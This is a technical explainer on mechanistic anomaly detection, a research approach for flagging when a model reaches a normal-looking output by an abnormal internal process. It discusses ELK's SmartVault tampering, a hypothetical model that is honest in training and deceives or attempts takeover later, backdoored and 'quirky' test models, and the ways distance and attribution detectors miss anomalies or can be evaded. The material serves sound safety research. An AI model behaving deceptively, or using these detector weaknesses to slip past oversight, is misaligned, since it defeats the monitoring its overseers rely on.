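# Defining a model's usual reasons in mechanistic anomaly detection

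## What it means for a model to act for its usual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an approach in AI safety research that tries to flag inputs on which an AI model produces a normal-looking output through an abnormal internal process. Researchers start with examples on which they trust both the outputs and the way the model produced them, and they check each new input against those examples. They do not need to understand the process itself. Ideally, they would understand a neural network well enough to see directly when it did something odd, but Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, still describe full reverse engineering of large networks as intractable. Detecting that something has changed should be easier than working out what it is, but it still requires a measurable definition of the model's usual reasons.

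### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond, is full of sensors and actuators, and is run by an AI system. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the cameras will show. A search procedure then tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people, with the diamond still on its pedestal. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. But the cameras can show a diamond either because it is there or because something has tampered with them, so a plan that protects the diamond and a plan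 that fakes the footage get the same score.

To predict the footage correctly when tampering stops the camera from showing the room, a predictor must take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts. The obvious first attempt is to add a second output, a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, so its answer is that the diamond is gone whenever the predictor represents it as gone. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so its answer is that the diamond is safe whenever it looks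 safe. Their answers differ only in situations where nobody can check them. ARC summed up the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise and prove part of this worry. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. Suppose an evaluator gives perfect feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. Any training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may then produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up reproducing the evaluator's verdicts. The proof assumes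 that developers and agent share one list of variables describing the world, which sets aside the translation difficulty ARC began with, so the real problem is presumably no easier. The theorem rules out a guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone, but it does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

### Asking for the normal reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera when there is no tampering, then testing on each new input whether that reason still applies. This method doesn't require asking the model any questions.

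Christiano looks for reasons that refer only to the model's weights and inputs. Such an explanation should exist because, once training is over, the weights determine what the model does. If the model predicts a steady image of a diamond, the explanation would show why this particular computation, run on these inputs, yields millions of pixels that show the same diamond from several angles and from one moment to the next. It is also true that the model predicts this image because training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds stay put, but Christiano sets this kind of explanation aside.

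Suppose we explain a diamond's unchanging image on video by saying that light keeps reflecting off atoms that stay in place. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way, which the old explanation does not cover. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica were correct to the last atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything where it was. If a robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define what he did as not stealing it.

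In the abstract version, *f* is a function that takes an input and returns a real number. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the training set *D*, *f*(*x*) varies around its mean, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the question is how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much from something new.

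That question is precise only once "reasons" is defined, and Christiano says he lacks an adequate definition. The second use he has in mind for one involves a model with its own goals, which predicts accurately during training because it needs to survive training, then starts giving deliberately false answers once it can gain by them. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network. On *D*, the outputs vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. Later, they vary because the policy does. A detector that only logged which parts were active could miss this change, so a definition that covers this case needs more than a list of active parts.

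### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than the mechanistic version. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu describes a factory that makes widgets. Nobody can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures each one and rejects any that is more than a few standard deviations from average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to how a model handles an input. A model can handle an unusual input in its usual way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

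A model that learned to add during training might later receive two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm as before, its processing is normal even though the input is unusual, and Xu would not want an alarm.

For the opposite case, Filan proposes an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and tries to take over from day 50 on. Xu supposes that training stops at day 40. The request on day 50 could match one from day 3 word for word, and a date one day later is an innocuous change in input, but the check gives a different result for the first time. Xu answers that any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way. That is no longer true on day 50, so the detector should raise an alarm even if nobody can tell what the other branch does.

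Xu concedes that a rule that flags every change in something that was constant during training would also flag the first time a model trained only on pre-2024 data sees the year 2024. So the line between new input and new processing depends on how finely the explanation divides the processing. The addition case makes that line look easier to draw than it is.

### An example with two routes

The following function is an illustration made for this text, small enough to check by hand. Let

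*u* = *z* + *e*₁,  *v* = *z* + *e*₂,  *f* = *uv*,

where *z*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and have mean zero, *z* has variance 0.9, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ each have variance 0.1. One can think of *u* and *v* as the readings of two sensors in the vault. The diamond, *z*, moves both of them, while each *e* is a disturbance that reaches only one. The output *f* is large when the two readings are far from zero in the same direction. Now compare two inputs:

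| | *z* | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *u* | *v* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Anomalous input | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The sensor readings agree in both rows, and the output is the same. The readings agree in the first row because the same thing moves both sensors, and in the second because two separate disturbances happen to match.

Multiplying out gives *f* = *z*² + *ze*₁ + *ze*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂. On the training distribution the first term averages 0.9 and the others average zero, so E[*f*] = 0.9, all of it from *z*. If the variables are also Gaussian, *f* has variance 1.81, of which *z*² contributes 1.62 and *e*₁*e*₂ only 0.01. The deviation Christiano asks about is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 on both inputs. On the normal input, all of it comes from *z*². On the anomalous input, *z*² contributes −0.9 and *e*₁*e*₂, which explains almost none of the variation in training,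 contributes +4. A good detector should separate the two inputs for that reason.

A detector with access to *e*₁, *e*₂ and *z* could easily tell the two rows apart, because a value of 2 is more than six standard deviations from the mean for *e*₁ or *e*₂ and only about two for *z*. A detector with access only to *u* and *v* could not, because their values are the same in both rows.

### What the builder of a detector has to decide

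Someone has to choose the trusted set, the examples on which the model's outputs and its reasons for them are both assumed to be good. In the set-up that Keenan and colleagues use, the defender receives a trained model without knowing how or on what data it was trained, and the trusted set alone defines normal behaviour. If tampering has slipped into that set, the detector will treat it as normal. People can also vouch most easily for easy examples, so the detector will later be run on harder ones that differ from the trusted set for harmless reasons.

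The number of clean examples also matters. Xu points out to Filan that with a million clean examples, and new inputs drawn from the same distribution, a detector can flag everything it has never seen, because only about one in a million inputs will be a false alarm. This argument no longer holds once the distribution shifts.

Researchers must also choose what to record. They could record the activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input), estimates of how much each part of the network affected the output, or the way the output responds to small changes in the weights. None of these comes with labels that show where one mechanism stops and another starts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons, attention heads and layers are poor units for separating mechanisms. A single neuron, for example,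 often responds to several kinds of feature. In the two-route example, the choice is whether to record *u* and *v* or what lies behind them.

A detector needs a rule for comparing a new input with the trusted ones, whatever it records. It might measure how far the input lies from the trusted average, look for a few trusted examples that resemble it, or test whether an explanation that worked on the trusted set still works. These rules can disagree. If a model has many legitimate ways of recognising a diamond, an input that triggers one of them may be far from the trusted average but close to a few trusted examples.

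The comparison yields a score, and the detector raises an alarm only when that score is above some threshold. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. They add that the threshold may be hard to set when the builder has only easy examples to fit the detector on but wants it not to flag hard but honest ones.

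### Stand-ins for the real thing

Testing a detector requires cases where the experimenter already knows which mechanism produced the output. Researchers have no reliable supply of models that become deceptive on their own, so they build substitutes, most often backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that can produce the same output in response to the features of an airplane or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to react to.

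ARC recommends backdoors as a first test because they provide two clearly different mechanisms and a known right answer, even in tiny models. The defender has to recognise a triggered input, which ARC expects to be far easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without being shown a triggered input. The test is harder if the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor.

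Quirky models come closer to the problem of untrustworthy answers. Mallen and colleagues made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. They trained each to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and by a fixed faulty rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the true answer with the first digit raised by one. So Alice accepts 34 + 25 = 59 and rejects 69, and Bob does the reverse. Shown 34 + 25 = 80, both answer "False". Questions like this last one best fit the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, because under Bob's name the model gives the right answer by the faulty rule.

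In the first version, a detector could do perfectly by checking which of the two names was in the prompt, but the triggers for real misbehaviour are likely to be subtler. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like ones. Their trusted set contains only the easiest quarter of the questions, under four of the Alice-like names. The test questions come from the hardest quarter, under twelve other names of each kind. A detector that simply flags unfamiliar names or hard questions will therefore also flag honest answers.

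These test cases remain artificial because somebody trained the bad behaviour into the backdoored or quirky model by example, whereas the worry is that a model will misbehave for the first time after deployment. ARC would like to see tests on distinctions that ordinary models already make. For example, a character in a story may get a fact wrong because the language model lacks the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or lying.

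Most of these experiments report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is attractive because nobody has to pick a threshold, but for the same reason a detector with a good AUROC can be impractical to use. Suppose one input in a million is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of the anomalies while wrongly flagging 1% of normal inputs. Its AUROC could easily be 0.95, yet it would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every anomaly it caught.

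The data available beforehand also matters. In online detection, as Johnston and colleagues define it, the builder has only the trusted set and must catch an anomaly the first time one occurs. In offline detection, the builder also has the test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. Offline detection suits lower stakes, where developers can collect misbehaviour as it arises and gradually improve at filtering it out. It may also be easier. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reasons that if a model has only a few abnormal modes of operation, a large set of untrusted inputs will contain many examples of each, but that this advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new kind. Bob has a single faulty rule per set of questions, so offline scores on quirky models probably overstate how well the method works.

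### Three families of definitions

Proposals for defining a model's usual reasons fall into three families. The simplest treats normal processing as a region in activation space and scores a new input by its distance from that region. Attribution methods trace an output back to the parts of the model or the trusted examples it depends on, and check whether this pattern of dependence departs from the normal one. ARC looks for a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted set, called a heuristic explanation, and checks whether it still accounts for the output on the new input. This approach also needs a rule for picking out the good reasons from everything the explanation contains.

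## Distance from normal activations

Most detectors that treat normal processing as a region in activation space use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a dataset's mean relative to the data's variances and correlations.

### Building the detector

The builder starts by choosing what to record. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Every layer updates that list. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries, so a prompt of a few hundred tokens produces tens of millions of numbers across the 32 layers. Builders therefore record only some layers and tokens. Keenan and colleagues chose eight of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, spaced through the network, for their baseline Mahalanobis detector. When they trained a model to evade this detector, they used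 the activations at the final token. By then the model has processed all the earlier text, though a fact that matters to the output may show more clearly at another token or layer.

Running the model on the trusted set gives one vector of activations per example. The builder averages these vectors to get the mean, μ, and computes their covariance matrix, Σ, which holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. A new input with activations *x* then gets the score

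√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, rewrite the squared score as the sum of *y*ᵢ²/λᵢ over perpendicular directions, where λᵢ is the variance of the trusted activations along direction *i* and *y*ᵢ is how far the new input lies from the mean along it. The same displacement therefore raises the score more in directions where the trusted activations vary less. In the two-route example, *u* and *v* each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both readings rise together, and only 0.1 perpendicular to it. So an input with *u* = 1 and *v* = −1 scores 4.47, while one with *u* = *v* = 2 scores 2.05, although it is twice as far from the mean in Euclidean distance.

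The formula divides by variances, so underestimating a variance inflates the distance. With fewer examples than activations, some directions show no variance at all and Σ has no inverse. With somewhat more examples, some variances are still badly underestimated. Keenan and colleagues fit their detector on 4,409 clean examples, about twice the 2,304 entries in Gemma's hidden state. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that a sample of this size would give estimates ranging from about 0.08 to 3. A displacement along the direction with the lowest estimate would then count about 13 times as much as it should.

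The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a simpler matrix, usually one with no correlations and every variance set to the average. Keenan and colleagues use a shrinkage of 0.05, which in this form gives the simpler matrix 5% of the weight. That would raise the lowest of the estimates above from 0.08 to about 0.12, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the two-route example, it would raise the smaller variance from 0.1 to 0.145 and lower the score of the input with *u* = 1 and *v* = −1 from 4.47 to 3.71.

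The builder has to combine the separate scores from each recorded layer. Keenan and colleagues pool the scores from their eight layers. A weighted sum could favour the layers where anomalies are easiest to detect, but finding the best weights requires examples of anomalies. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) omits that step for this reason. Alternatively, the builder can join the activations from all the layers into one long vector before computing the distance, so that Σ also describes how the layers vary together.

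Finally, the builder needs a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing one that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms on trusted data, such as 5%. For a Mahalanobis detector, the builder should set the threshold on trusted examples that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, because the examples used for fitting look closer to the mean than new ones. With 4,409 examples, 2,304 activations and no shrinkage, the squared distance of a harmless new input would average about twice that of the fitted examples, so a threshold set on the fitted examples would flag almost every new input.

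### What the score takes to be normal

A Mahalanobis detector reduces the usual explanation of the model's behaviour to the means, variances and covariances of the hidden state's activations. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, these statistics describe it completely, and ranking inputs by distance also ranks them by how improbable their activations are. For any other distribution, an input can break a regularity in the trusted data without raising its anomaly score.

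Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research, warns that whatever makes a hidden state anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations, and gives the product of three activations as a possible example. The distance can miss such a feature entirely. Suppose three activations always equal +1 or −1, and their product is +1 on every trusted example, with the four possible combinations equally common. Each activation then averages zero and no two are correlated. An input on which the product is −1 differs from every trusted example in this respect, but its distance is √3, the same as theirs.

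In the two-route example, the result depends on what the builder records. With only *u* and *v*, the normal and anomalous inputs both score 2.05. If the variables are Gaussian, a threshold of 2.45 gives 5% false alarms, so neither input raises an alarm. If the builder also records *z*, the normal input scores 2.11 and the anomalous one 8.94, and the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 2.80. The detector now catches the anomaly without any information about what *z* stands for or that *e*₁ and *e*₂ exist. The builder doesn't need to record *z* as a single activation, because the Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear remixing of the recorded numbers. Three linearly independent mixtures of *u*, *v* and *z* would give the same scores.

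This is an advantage because single neurons correspond poorly to mechanisms. But the recorded activations must contain a trace of the cause. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their Mahalanobis distance from the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats. A mechanistic anomaly should be easier to detect, since tampering that affects the output must leave a trace somewhere in the computation, though perhaps not in the layers and tokens that the builder chose to record.

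### Rare directions and influential ones

Suppose the builder records one more activation, *w*, which is independent of the others, has mean zero and variance 1, and is not used by *f*. If *w* = 10 on the normal input, the output is still 4 and still comes from *z*², but the score rises from 2.11 to 10.22, above the anomalous input's 8.94. Conversely, replacing *f* = *uv* with any other function of the same activations leaves every score unchanged, because the formula uses μ and Σ but no information about what the rest of the network does with *x*.

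Neyman makes the same objection to looking for outliers among activations. A naive search treats every direction as equally important, although some may influence the model's behaviour far more than others. Dividing by the variance does not fix this, because it weights each direction by how rare a displacement along it is, which need not match how much that displacement affects the output.

Irrelevant activations make forgeries harder to detect even when none of them takes an extreme value. Suppose the hidden state contains *u*, *v*, *z* and 4,093 other independent Gaussian activations that *f* never uses, for a total of 4,096, the same as in Llama's. The squared score of a harmless input then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The forged readings add about 77 to that average, less than one standard deviation. The detector could separate such forgeries from normal inputs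 almost perfectly with three recorded activations, but its AUROC falls to about 0.73 with 4,096.

Something similar happens in real networks. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in a hundred categories, and tried to detect photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten other categories. The CIFAR-10 photographs stood out along the 120 directions in which the trusted activations varied most. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions added so much to every score that the AUROC was only 0.75.

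Kamoi and Kobayashi found almost the opposite. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unusual inputs. The nine directions of greatest variance in its activations were enough to classify ordinary photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512. The other 503 gave 20.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But a Mahalanobis distance computed from those 503 directions detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the full distance. The first nine gave 0.88.

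This result is good news for detecting photographs of the wrong kind, but it is a concern for mechanistic anomaly detection, because it shows that a detector can do very well by relying on features of the input that the model barely uses to reach its answer. Such a detector would flag Xu's addition problem with unusually large numbers, even though the model adds them in its usual way.

The two experiments also suggest that no fixed choice between high-variance and low-variance directions will work for every anomaly. Li and colleagues tested this more directly on four image classifiers. For each kind of unusual image, they picked the set of directions that detected it best, which raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But when they tried the chosen directions on other kinds of image in one of the models, detection got worse. Choosing directions this way requires examples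 of the anomaly. Attribution methods instead use the model itself to estimate which directions influence its output.

### Other ways to draw the region

Several variants keep the idea of a normal region but change what it describes. Mallen and colleagues replace raw activations with the outputs of probes, simple classifiers that estimate from one layer's activations whether a statement is true. They train a probe on each layer, combine the outputs into one vector and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for trusted questions. An input now counts as normal if the evidence for its answer develops from layer to layer in the usual way. An activation like *w* no longer affects the distance if it is unrelated to truth, and the covariance matrix shrinks from thousands of rows to a few dozen. However, the builder must choose truth as the feature to watch in advance, and the method will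 miss an anomaly that doesn't change the probes' outputs.

Ren and colleagues' fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance. For a classifier, it takes the squared distance to each category's mean and subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all the training data, with a different covariance matrix for each of the two distances. The score is the smallest of these differences, so an input counts as normal if it is close to some category's mean relative to its distance from the overall mean. In the earlier example, *w* = 10 adds 100 to both squared distances if *w* varies equally in both sets, so its contribution cancels. This depends on *w* having the same distribution in both sets, not on *f* ignoring it. The fix raised the AUROC on the CIFAR photographs from 0.75 to 0.81, but the plain distance did about as well or slightly better for several models that Ren and colleagues had first fine-tuned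 on the task. Mallen and colleagues found that a simplified version of the relative distance did worse than the plain distance on quirky models, possibly in part because those models are also fine-tuned on their tasks.

Mahalanobis++ rescales every activation vector to length one before computing the distance, so that only its direction counts. Müller and Hein (2025) introduced it in *Mahalanobis++* after finding that the plain distance worked far better on some image classifiers than on others of similar accuracy. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the plain distance also accepted 58.2% of unusual ones on one network and 31.3% on another. Müller and Hein traced the gap to the length of the vectors, which would hardly vary if the activations were Gaussian but varied a great deal in the first network. Images that produced short vectors, including plain single-coloured ones,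 landed near the mean and passed as normal. Rescaling improved detection consistently across 44 models, but it discards the length of each vector. In the two-route example with *u* and *v* recorded, inputs with *u* = *v* = 2 and *u* = *v* = 20 would become identical, although *f* is 4 for one and 400 for the other.

Other variants allow the normal region to have a more complicated shape than an ellipsoid. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted examples around a new input with the density around its nearest neighbours, so an input can count as normal by resembling a few trusted examples instead of their average. Keenan and colleagues also test a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress trusted activations, here to 32 numbers, and rebuild them. Activations that it rebuilds accurately count as normal. A normalising flow is an invertible function that learns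 to turn activations into a simple distribution, which lets the builder calculate how probable they are. EleutherAI used flows that it had trained on the original Llama model before the quirky fine-tuning. Scoring inputs by the flows' own probabilities worked poorly, perhaps because the fine-tuning or the new prompts had shifted the whole distribution.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a small number of features from a large dictionary. The builder can then count the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set, so normality depends on which features are active instead of how strongly. In practice, this differs little from using a distance. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across quirky tasks and layers, and found that the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with that of the feature count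 and at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor. When EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to the output of its normalising flows, the results were indistinguishable from those on the raw activations. On these models at least, the shape of the normal region matters much less than the choice to define one in the activations.

The quantum entropy score changes the data instead. It works offline, using untrusted inputs as well as trusted ones. The builder first rescales all activations so that the trusted ones have variance 1 in every direction, then looks for directions in which the untrusted ones vary more. If *h* is a rescaled and centred vector and *S* is the covariance matrix of the untrusted inputs in the same units, the score, which *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses to filter out poisoned data, is

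*h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*),  with *Q* = exp(α(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1)).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries, and ‖*S*‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Setting α to zero gives the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of activations. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the single direction with the most excess variance. Suppose one in ten untrusted inputs is a forgery like the anomalous one in the two-route example, and the relevant activations are mixed with 4,093 irrelevant ones. Along the direction in which the forgeries differ, the average squared displacement of the untrusted inputs would be 8.9 instead of 1. With a large α and enough inputs to find that direction, a forgery would score about 80 and a harmless input about 1.

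### The case for measuring distance

Distance detectors require little from their builder. The activations come from a single forward pass, which the model has to make anyway to answer. The builder needs no examples of bad behaviour and no theory of how the model works or might go wrong. Ren and colleagues applied the same formula to photographs, DNA sequences and typed customer requests.

A different mechanism must leave a difference in the activations somewhere, because if two inputs produced the same activations at every token of some layer, everything the network computed after that layer would also be the same. A distance detector can pick up this difference without anyone having to say in advance what it will look like, provided that the builder has recorded activations in the right place and the difference is large compared with ordinary variation. An attacker who controls the training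 can try to keep the difference small, as Keenan and colleagues did.

EleutherAI measured the size of the difference in the quirky models as the squared distance between the average hidden states under Alice's and Bob's names, divided by the total variance. The Mahalanobis detector worked well where this ratio was high and poorly where it was low, with three notable exceptions across the layers and tasks. But computing the ratio requires examples of Bob's behaviour, and the ratio was only weakly related to anything EleutherAI measured in the models' outputs. A builder who has only trusted examples therefore has no good way to predict whether the detector will work.

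## Attribution to the model's parts, and the tests on quirky models

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one internal part of the model took a reference value instead of its actual one. It therefore accounts for how the rest of the network uses the activations, which a distance computed from activations does not. A detector built on attribution patching treats the usual explanation of the model's behaviour as a pattern of causal contributions, and flags inputs on which the contributions came from different parts than usual.

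### From activations to effects

The builder first chooses the parts and a single number to stand for the output. EleutherAI mostly used attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. For the output it used the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. A forward pass gives each part's value *a*ᵢ. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradient ∂*f*/∂*a*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with that part. The estimated effect of moving the part to its reference value *r*ᵢ is

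(*r*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) · ∂*f*/∂*a*ᵢ.

An attention head produces a list of numbers, so its effect is the sum of these products over the list.

To measure the effects exactly, the builder would have to rerun the model for each part. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models in most of these tests, each have 32 attention heads in each of 32 layers, so this would take 1,024 extra runs per input. With the gradient, the builder can estimate all 1,024 effects from one backward pass. The builder collects the effects into a vector for each trusted example, then scores the vector for a new input with the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor or any other outlier score. As far as Johnston and colleagues know, nobody had used attribution patching for this purpose before.

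In the two-route example, take *z*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ as the parts and zero, which is also their average, as the reference. The gradient of *f* = (*z* + *e*₁)(*z* + *e*₂) is *u* + *v* for *z*, *v* for *e*₁ and *u* for *e*₂. Since *u* = *v* = 2 on both inputs, the gradients are the same on both, but the effects are not:

| | *z* | *e*₁ | *e*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on both inputs | 4 | 2 | 2 |
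| Effects on the normal input | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Effects on the anomalous input | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The two vectors have no nonzero entry in common. If the variables are Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance of the effects from their trusted average is 2.4 for the normal input and 17.4 for the anomalous one. The same distances computed from the values of *z*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are 2.1 and 8.9, so multiplying by the gradient makes the anomaly stand out more.

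Attribution also shows that the builder can drop *w*, the unused activation that caused the distance detector's error. The gradient for *w* is zero, so its effect is zero whether *w* is 0 or 10. For the same reason, the builder can drop the 4,093 irrelevant activations that hid the forgery in the previous section.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

On the normal input, removing *z* sets both readings to zero and changes *f* from 4 to 0, so the gradient estimate of −8 is twice the true effect of −4. The estimate is too large because *f* equals *z*² when both disturbances are zero, and attribution patching uses the slope at *z* = 2 all the way down to zero, although the curve flattens on the way. On the anomalous input, each estimate of −4 is exactly right for removing one disturbance alone, but the two can't be added to get the joint effect, because removing both also changes *f* by only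 −4.

An error like this does little harm to a detector, because it inflates the effects on trusted inputs in much the same way. Sharp thresholds are more dangerous. Filan's AI checks the date and behaves well until day 50. If the reference is the trusted average, the check's effect is zero throughout training, because its value never differs from that average. On day 50 the effect should estimate how the output would change if the check had come out as usual, which is close to what we want to know. But if the rest of the network responds only when the check's value crosses a threshold, the gradient is near zero on either side of it. The estimated effect is then near zero too, even though restoring the usual value would reverse the model's behaviour.

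The effects also depend on the reference value. If the reference for *z* is 2 instead of 0, the effects become (0, 0, 0) on the normal input and (8, −4, −4) on the anomalous one. The output on the normal input no longer appears to depend on *z*, because *z* already has its reference value.

The choice of parts is a bigger problem, I would guess the biggest in principle, were the guess not already visible in the arithmetic.

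Suppose a layer holds *u*, *v* and *z* instead of *z*, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the next layer multiplies *u* by *v*. Both versions of the layer contain the same information, so the Mahalanobis distance of the activations is unchanged, but the effects of (*u*, *v*, *z*) are (−4, −4, 0) on both inputs. An attribution detector would miss an anomaly that a plain distance detector catches, because the parts it uses don't correspond to the two routes.

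### The first quirky models

Mallen and colleagues ran the first detection tests on quirky models in 2023, without attribution patching. They fitted their truth-probe detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

Five of the twelve sets of questions are arithmetic. In most of the others, Bob follows a rule of thumb that is often right. He says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is positive, and that it has more than 30,000 inhabitants if its country is among the ten most populous. He judges a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones. In natural language inference (NLI), where the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never". In SciQ, a set of science questions, he accepts an answer if it appears in the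 accompanying passage. The measure of difficulty also depends on the task. Questions about cities count as harder when the city is smaller, and sums count as harder when the smaller of the two numbers is greater.

The best probes averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over eleven tasks. They scored at least 0.99 on eight of them, but 0.88 on capital cities, 0.83 on SciQ and 0.79 on book authorship. On those three, the models had barely learned to answer differently under Bob's name, so there was less to detect. Mallen and colleagues saw no significant variation between models.

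These scores depended partly on the two fixed names. When EleutherAI repeated the test with many Alice-like and Bob-like names, the same method did significantly worse. This was surprising, because a good truth probe should not depend on who is speaking. Johnston and colleagues found that the extra names also made detection using the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition.

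### Activations against attributions

EleutherAI then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B, leaving out the capitals and authors tasks because the model did not become quirky enough on them. It tried attribution because, where Alice and Bob disagree, some internal change might switch the answer from Bob's to Alice's. An input on which such a change has a large effect would then look different from the trusted ones.

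The simplest variant replaces each head's output with its mean and records one effect per head. A finer-grained variant resets the output only along its ten directions of greatest variance. A third drops the reference value and records only the size of the gradient. In the "probe shift" variant, EleutherAI trained a probe to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer, and compared each change's effect on the probe with its effect on the final output.

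The table gives AUROCs after combining scores across layers. The activation columns use the Mahalanobis distance, the attribution columns use mean replacement with the local outlier factor, and the offline columns use activations with the quantum entropy score. The Mistral figures are from EleutherAI's first update, and the Llama figures are from Johnston and colleagues.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, offline | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution | Llama, offline |
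|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | 0.97 | – | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
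| NLI | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| SciQ | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

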